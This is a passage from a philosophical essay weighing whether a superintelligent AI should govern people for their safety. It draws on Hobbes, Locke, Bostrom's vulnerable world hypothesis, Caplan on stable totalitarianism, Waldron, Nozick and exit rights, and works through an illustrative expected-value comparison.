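Price and Vold see the zoo as a likely result of making AI safe. People are tribal and find it easy to ignore the suffering of strangers. An AI that learned from them that some suffering does not matter might one day ignore its makers' suffering, so it has to be morally better than they are. Price and Vold infer that people will have to give it moral authority along with its intelligence.

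That last step does not follow. An AI can behave better than people without making them behave better, just as a kind woman can live among unkind neighbours without policing them. Its behaviour does put some pressure on people, however. If a manager asks the AI to help him hire his cousin over a better candidate and it refuses, it has discouraged him a little. But he can still hire his cousin without its help, and the AI restricts his freedom only if it prevents him from doing so.

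### Losing the ability to do wrong

Losing the ability to commit a wrong as grave as slavery is hardly a loss. A slave owner who has to free his slaves loses one option, while each slave gains nearly all the options of an ordinary life, so negative liberty increases overall. Mill's defence of individuality does not help the owner, because Mill did not think anyone's plan of life could include harming others. The case is even clearer on Pettit's account, because the freedom to keep slaves is a freedom to dominate.

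Good behaviour can deserve credit even when bad behaviour is impossible, though some people may doubt this. In 1969, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined a man who decides on his own to do something, unaware that someone would have made him do it if he had decided otherwise. Frankfurt thought the man was still responsible for his action. Likewise, Ruth deserves full credit for never wanting to own a slave, even if the AI would have stopped her. Someone who wants slaves and cannot get them deserves no credit, but nobody suffers from his bad character.

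Luck thinks it is clearly right to stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette. But he thinks it is clearly wrong to stop a parent from scolding a child a little too harshly, because such a petty wrong does too little harm to justify taking away the parent's freedom to bring up the child.

The philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in 1981 that people can have a right to do wrong. One of his examples is a lottery winner who spends all the money on racehorses and champagne and gives nothing to a desperately deserving charity. The winner acts badly, but he has a right to decide how to spend his money, and he would have little choice if that right covered only good decisions.

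The possibility of petty wrongs also gives some good acts their value. If Ruth keeps a promise to visit a friend in hospital when she could have gone to the beach, the friend learns that Ruth cares about her. If the AI would have made Ruth keep her promise, the friend learns much less from the visit. People could still find out who their friends are if the AI protected everyone from serious wrongs such as enslavement.

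Many wrongs fall between slavery and a harsh scolding in severity. Adultery, for example, may hurt a wife far more than a burglary would, but a husband who cannot cheat can hardly show that he is faithful. Luck expects a superintelligence to see the boundary between permissible and impermissible interference much more sharply than people do. It might predict the wife's pain precisely, but the boundary also depends on how much she values faithfulness that her husband was free to break, and another woman might value it differently.

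## Trading freedom for safety

Even people who value freedom highly may give some of it up to stay alive. How much they should give up depends on the danger they face and on how dangerous their protector might become.

### Hobbes and Locke

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argued that people should give up nearly all their freedom. Without government, he thought, people would compete for the same goods, attack first because they feared attack, and fight over insults. Nobody would farm or build, because others could take the results. To escape this, everyone agrees with everyone else to obey a single sovereign whose power has no legal limit. The sovereign promises nothing in this agreement and so cannot break it. Hobbes admitted that sovereigns may treat their subjects badly, but he thought even this was better than civil war, which England had just been through.

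Hobbes allowed subjects to resist anyone who tries to kill them, even if the sovereign ordered the killing, and held that they owe obedience only while the sovereign can protect them. A governing AI would probably meet this condition better than any king.

In *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), John Locke argued against defenders of absolute monarchy that trading freedom for safety in this way makes people less safe. He compared it to avoiding polecats and foxes by living among lions. He thought one ruler who commands 100,000 men was much worse to face than 100,000 separate men, because the ruler may have no better intentions than they do and is far stronger. An AI with 100,000 obedient robots would be worse still. Locke preferred a government with limited powers that people could overthrow if it betrayed them.

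Much of this disagreement is about facts. Locke expected people without a government to respect each other's rights much of the time, and he expected absolute rulers to abuse their power. Most people now live under states that keep them fairly safe, so Hobbes's argument supports a governing AI only if there is a danger those states cannot handle.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, published in 2019, holds that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilization will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and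 some have been grey, but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

The semi-anarchic condition is the present one, and it has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, even when more than 99% of people strongly oppose what they are doing.
- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
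- People and states have many different motives. A lot of them mainly pursue their own interests, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom's case for stronger control then has five steps:

1. Some future technology may make the world vulnerable. Bostrom leaves open whether one will, but thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that none will.
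2. People cannot realistically stop all technological development, and stopping it would be a catastrophe in itself because humanity would stagnate forever.
3. Secrecy, deterrence, restrictions on materials and attempts to change people's motives would each help in some cases but fail in others.
4. Extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance would together protect against most vulnerabilities.
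5. There is therefore a reason to create both, and the more likely the hypothesis is to be true, the stronger the reason.

The control that the world would need depends on the technology. Bostrom describes four kinds of vulnerability:

- **Easy mass destruction.** Individuals or small groups can do enormous damage. Suppose five semi-skilled people need a year to make a weapon. If it is one bulky nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If it is a virus that can kill billions, civilization would probably end within a few years.
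- **A safe first strike.** Powerful states have a strong incentive to attack. The Cold War might have gone this way if each side had been able to find and destroy all the other's nuclear submarines, because whichever attacked first would then have escaped retaliation.
- **Many small harms.** Huge numbers of people each gain a little from an act that is disastrous when everyone does it. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive that ordinary emissions would warm the planet by 15 or 20°C.
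- **A hidden accident.** A technology turns out to be catastrophic although nobody wanted to do harm. In 1954, American scientists expected a bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion.

Preventive policing is the natural remedy when individuals can easily cause mass destruction. It does little to prevent a first strike, because the states that run the police are also the possible attackers. To prevent one, even an AI with a narrow mandate would need authority over governments as well as individuals. Neither policing nor global governance helps much against a hidden accident, since even a perfectly coordinated world would run an experiment it didn't know was fatal. A superintelligence might find the mistake in the physicists' calculations, but it could do that as an adviser,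 without governing anyone.

### Why weaker measures fall short

Deterrence works fairly well against many small harms. Dangerous emissions take years to build up, so a government can fine polluters afterwards, and it hardly matters if a few avoid the fine. But the few people who want to destroy civilization do not fear punishment, and one of them may be able to destroy it alone.

Bostrom estimates that halving the number of potential attackers would cut the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5 or 10%, because the number needed to devastate civilization is uncertain by several powers of ten. For example, if the number needed could be anything from 1 to 10,000, with each power of ten equally likely, the chance that 8,000 potential attackers would be enough is log₁₀(8,000)/4, or about 98%. With 4,000, the chance is still about 90%.

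Governments can restrict rare materials, such as enriched uranium, but not things that are already in every home. They can keep a discovery secret for a while, until somebody else makes it independently. They can also screen the staff of the few laboratories able to use a new technology. This may give several years of protection, which might be long enough to prepare a better defence, but it ends once amateurs can do the same work in a garage.

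Bostrom also worries about waiting until the danger is obvious. A global surveillance system would take years to build, but a blogger might turn a published discovery into instructions for mass murder within days. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it unused. He admits that this would create a ready-made tool for a tyrant.

His paper barely addresses whether the benefits of these remedies outweigh their harms. He lists some dangers, such as despots who use surveillance to prevent rebellion, but explicitly gives no overall verdict. A reader can accept every step of his argument and still reject a governing AI, because the reasons against it may be stronger than the reasons he gives for it.

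### Doubts about the danger

It is hard to see how anyone could test the hypothesis. Nielsen points out that it covers every technology people could ever invent, and that they need the answer before a fatal one appears. He proposes a rough opposite, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that no such technology is likely to appear even if the world stays semi-anarchic. He thinks most people who work on advanced technology assume this without examining it.

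Nielsen imagines a planet to show that a world could be vulnerable without anyone suspecting it. The planet has an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium, with a thin inert coating protecting each grain. Fire is practically unknown there. But once the inhabitants understood enough chemistry, one of them could use a little oxygen and an intense spark to start a fire that spread across the sands, because burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations. Even if they support the scenario, it shows only that a vulnerable world is possible, not that Earth is one.

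Whether a technology is fatal also depends on what else people have invented. Cheap vaccines, good masks and clean indoor air could make a civilization-ending virus manageable without anybody watching what people do at home. Such defenses are the most attractive alternative to a governing AI, but they have to be in place almost everywhere before the first attack, because an attacker has to succeed only once.

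In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that Bostrom treats invention as nearly random. A driver whose car breaks down takes it to a mechanic, who knows roughly how the parts fit together and which ones tend to fail, rather than replacing or monitoring every part. Ćirković wants researchers to map possible technologies in a similar way, so that people can identify the black balls in advance and avoid inventing them. He offers this as an addition to Bostrom's proposals. The map would be useful, but terrorists could also use it to find dangerous technologies, so its makers would have to keep the most important parts secret.

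### Doubts about the remedy

Surveillance might create some of the enemies it is meant to catch. Ćirković cites Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which Ye Wenjie, a gifted astrophysics graduate, sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. She comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade. Ćirković suggests that a significant share of the people who want to destroy civilization were radicalized by totalitarian rule. More surveillance could produce more of them, which would seem to justify still more surveillance.

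Whether this would defeat the purpose depends on how many more plotters surveillance would create. If it stopped 90% of 8,000 plotters, 800 would get through. The number of plotters would have to rise tenfold, to 80,000, before as many got through as without surveillance. A novel is not evidence that the effect would be anywhere near that large. The worry is more serious for an AI with a broad mandate, which would give almost everybody a grievance, than for one that only checked orders for dangerous DNA.

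A powerful ruler can also cause the kind of disaster it exists to prevent. The famine that followed Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward killed tens of millions of people, and no foreign enemy was involved. Bostrom suggests that a global authority might ban nuclear weapons but keep some itself in case a state rearmed. If it used them, it could kill millions of people to prevent a nuclear war.

The economist Bryan Caplan has made the best-known case that the remedy could be worse than the danger. In a post on Econlib (2005), he notes that the main totalitarian regimes did not last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao's. Caplan thinks such regimes are most vulnerable when a new leader takes over, and that rival countries keep them vulnerable. A new leader who can see that people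 abroad are richer and freer may lose faith in the system. Under a totalitarian world government, a new leader would have no foreign country to compare it with.

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* summarises the changes that Caplan thinks could make a totalitarian regime last: the disappearance of rivals, better surveillance, ways of engineering people's behaviour, and leaders who live much longer. A worldwide governing AI could bring all of these at once and would never need a successor, which is why lock-in is such a concern. Caplan put a 5% chance on a totalitarian world government emerging in the next thousand years and lasting at least another thousand, though he describes the figure as guesswork. He also fears that exaggerated warnings of doom could become the excuse for creating such a government.

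In his chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Caplan also claims that totalitarian regimes are worse at foreseeing disasters but in some ways better equipped to deal with those they take seriously, which partly supports the other side. A superintelligence would presumably foresee more than a dictator whose officials are afraid to bring him bad news, but it might get less help from the public if people were afraid to talk to it.

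The usual reply to Caplan is that permanent tyranny is hard to achieve. *Stable totalitarianism* says that the path to it "involves multiple unlikely steps". A regime would have to dominate much of the world and then entrench itself. This is much less reassuring about a governing AI than about ordinary dictators, because the AI's makers would be taking several of those steps on purpose.

The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* argues that the world's problems can be solved without a world government. The record of voluntary cooperation is mixed. Bostrom points out that countries agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, but decades of effort have not rid the world of nuclear weapons, even though every side accepted that the threat was real.

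### A worked comparison

A simple calculation shows what each side would have to establish. Let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe that the AI would prevent, and *L* the loss if it happened. Let *q* be the chance that the AI's rule turns into permanent misrule, and *M* the loss from that. Finally, let *c* be the liberty that people would certainly lose even if the AI governed well. If the AI removes the danger completely, its rule pays when

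*p* × *L* > *q* × *M* + *c*

Suppose both disasters are equally bad, with *L* = *M* = 100, and that *p* is 10% and *q* is 5%. The AI then prevents an expected loss of 10 and creates an expected loss of 5. If the certain loss of liberty, *c*, is 2, the total loss under the AI is 7, which is less than 10, so rule by the AI is better. If *c* is 10, the total is 15 and rule by the AI is worse. The two options are equal when *c* = 5.

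These numbers are invented, and fairly small changes reverse the answer:

| Change to the example | Expected loss prevented | Expected loss from misrule | Rule pays if *c* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| The AI prevents only 60% of catastrophes | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Vaccines and laboratory controls would cut *p* to 4% anyway | 4 | 5 | Never pays |
| Permanent misrule is three times as bad as the catastrophe | 10 | 15 | Never pays |
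| The chance of permanent misrule is already 3% without the AI | 10 | 2 | 8 |

The case where vaccines provide much of the protection matters most in practice. People should compare a governing AI with the best measures that leave everyone freer, but they often compare it with doing nothing.

The relative size of *M* and *L* is also open to dispute. A civilization could recover from losing 15% of its people, but not from permanent misrule. Someone who expects the catastrophe to cause extinction could reply that tyranny at least leaves people alive. But a future in which people suffered forever might be worse than extinction.

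The last row reflects a point Bostrom makes in defence of surveillance. If frightened governments would otherwise hastily build a brutal system during a crisis, a more careful one built in calmer times might reduce the total risk of tyranny. This supports the case for an AI only if people would stop at the careful system.

### Who pays, and whether liberty has a price

In the calculation, *c* is an average, so some people can lose far more than they gain even if everyone else benefits. If the average cost is 2 but falls entirely on 1% of the population, each of those people loses 200, twice the average loss from the catastrophe itself, and gains only 5 from the extra safety.

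Waldron makes this objection in a 2003 article about the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Politicians spoke of a new balance between security and liberty, as if each citizen were giving up some freedom in return for some safety. Waldron argues that most citizens would lose very little liberty while members of a few suspected minorities might lose a great deal, so the majority would gain safety mainly through other people's loss of liberty. Under a governing AI, the people who lose the most liberty might include biologists, farmers with a lot of fertiliser, or anyone else who often sets off false alarms.

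Waldron had other doubts about the idea of balancing liberty against security. Some rights exist to stop people from weighing an individual's interests against the public good, so a small increase in danger cannot justify restricting them. The power that a state gains over terrorists may threaten other people too, so a loss of liberty can also be a loss of security. A frightened public may want its government to act harshly whether or not this makes anyone safer. Waldron therefore wanted evidence that a restriction would work before anyone discussed whether it was worth the loss of liberty.

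Some loss of liberty may still be justified for the sake of safety. People put up with searches at airports, and few would refuse a search that was certain to save a million lives. Even Robert Nozick, who treated rights as strict limits on what anyone may do to a person, left open whether it could be right to violate them to prevent a moral catastrophe. That exception would cover violating rights to stop a plague, but it would hardly cover violating them to stop someone from insulting another person.

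People value liberty differently, so no single value of *c* suits everyone. Some people might mind wearing a camera much more than others. The AI could ask people how much they minded, but whoever added up the answers would still have to decide how much weight to give one person's strong objection against the mild approval of many others.

### What a broad mandate would need

Bostrom himself says that the vulnerable world hypothesis supports only a narrow mandate. It gives a reason to suppress activities that a very large majority strongly disapproves of, and to solve international problems that could devastate civilization. It supports other kinds of control only so far as they help create the ability to do these two things.

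A separate argument for a criminal-law mandate does not depend on guessing *p*, because there will be assaults next year. The benefit of preventing them is real but limited, because better human policing could also prevent some.

The extra benefits of a broad mandate would have to outweigh the extra losses. Suppose that in the original example a narrow mandate reduces liberty by 2, which leaves a net gain of 3. Extending the AI's authority to everyday conduct might raise the loss of liberty, *c*, to 10 and *q* to 7%, since an AI that supervises family life has more ways to go wrong. The extra loss is 8 + 2 = 10. The reduction in rudeness, favouritism and broken promises would therefore have to be worth more than 10, which is as much as the whole expected loss from the catastrophe.

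Supporters of letting an AI govern social conduct would also have to solve the problems of judging intent and agreeing on rules, and explain why advice would not be enough. All three are possible in principle, but the danger of engineered plagues is irrelevant to them.

### Making the trade less costly

The AI's makers could reduce *c* and *q* together by limiting what it can see and do. Bostrom mentions "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must approve a surveillance system before it operates, and officials see only the information they need. Nielsen is somewhat encouraged by how little harm Apple and Google seem to have done to individuals, considering how much they know. Apple has far more information about him than the Stasi had about most citizens. But Apple cannot arrest him, and he can buy another phone, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of how a monopoly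 with police powers would act.

An expiry date makes sense if the danger is temporary. Suppose there is a 1% chance of catastrophe each year until everyone has a good vaccine, and this takes 20 years. An AI that governed for those 20 years would remove a total risk of about 18%, and could then leave. An AI that stayed would keep restricting people's freedom after the danger had passed. But if no good defence is ever possible, the danger would return when the AI left. People might then keep renewing its authority, as with the AI Nanny.

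Consent could make the trade fairer, though it is hard to obtain from everyone. Hobbes considered an agreement made out of fear binding, and consent of that kind is nearly worthless as a protection. Locke thought that people tacitly consent to a government by living in its territory or even travelling on its roads. In 1748 David Hume replied that a poor man who cannot afford to leave has not agreed to stay. He compared Locke's view to saying that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep accepts the captain's authority because he is free to jump into the sea. If an AI governed the whole world, even rich people could not move out of its territory.

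Universal consent is least practical for a narrow mandate, because one person who opts out and releases a virus endangers everybody. It works better for everyday conduct. A group of friends can ask an AI to stop them from gossiping, and their neighbours can go on gossiping.

### Communities that people can leave

Nozick extended this idea to whole societies in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that no single way of life could be best for everyone because people differ so much. He therefore proposed a framework in which people could found whatever communities they liked. Because members could leave, a community could impose strict rules on them that the framework could never impose on everyone.

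The blogger Scott Alexander described a similar world in "Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism" (2014). People who disagree about how to live move to different islands and set up their own societies. A central government keeps the islands from fighting or polluting each other, and makes sure anyone who wants to leave an island can.

A governing AI could be that central government. It would prevent plagues and wars everywhere, while each community decided its own rules about speech, sex and manners. Some might ask the AI to enforce those rules, and others might ban it from their streets except in emergencies. People could also compare the results, so if a community with strict politeness rules turned out to be lonely, its neighbours would know not to copy it.

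The right to leave protects people only if they can leave without losing too much. Suppose giving up her home, her friends and her language would make a woman 40 points worse off on some scale. Her community can then treat her up to 40 points worse than the next one would before she has a reason to go. The philosopher Susan Moller Okin pointed out in 2002 that the girls and women with the most reason to leave a community are often the least able to, because they have had less schooling, married young, or grown up unable to imagine another life. An AI could pay for a woman's journey and new home, but it could not replace her family.

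A right to leave one community for another also does not protect people from the AI itself, since a failure of the AI would affect every island. Letting people move reduces the certain loss of liberty, *c*, but not *q*, the chance of permanent misrule. Reducing *q* would require leaving some force on the islands that the AI did not control, and such a force might also be able to release a plague.

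### Children

Children do not choose the community they are born into, and a small child cannot leave it. Nozick saw this as a difficulty for his own framework. Children need to know what other ways of life exist, but their parents may think it essential to keep this from them. Alexander's central government requires every child to learn about the other islands and the right to leave.

American courts have faced a milder version of the problem. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about age 14. The parents believed high school would draw their children away from the faith. Justice William Douglas objected that the court should have asked the children what they wanted, since a child who hoped to become a pianist or an astronaut would need more schooling. Amish teenagers can leave the community,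 but those who do must compete for work with people who finished school.

An AI that guaranteed every child a real chance to leave would have to stop parents from confining their children, and also check that children learned to read, heard about life elsewhere and had someone outside the family to talk to. This would mean overruling some parents about how to raise their children, which goes well beyond a narrow mandate. The makers could give the job to human teachers and judges instead. These teachers and judges would miss some children whom an AI would have found, but a parent who thought they had gone too far could argue with them, and voters could change their rules.
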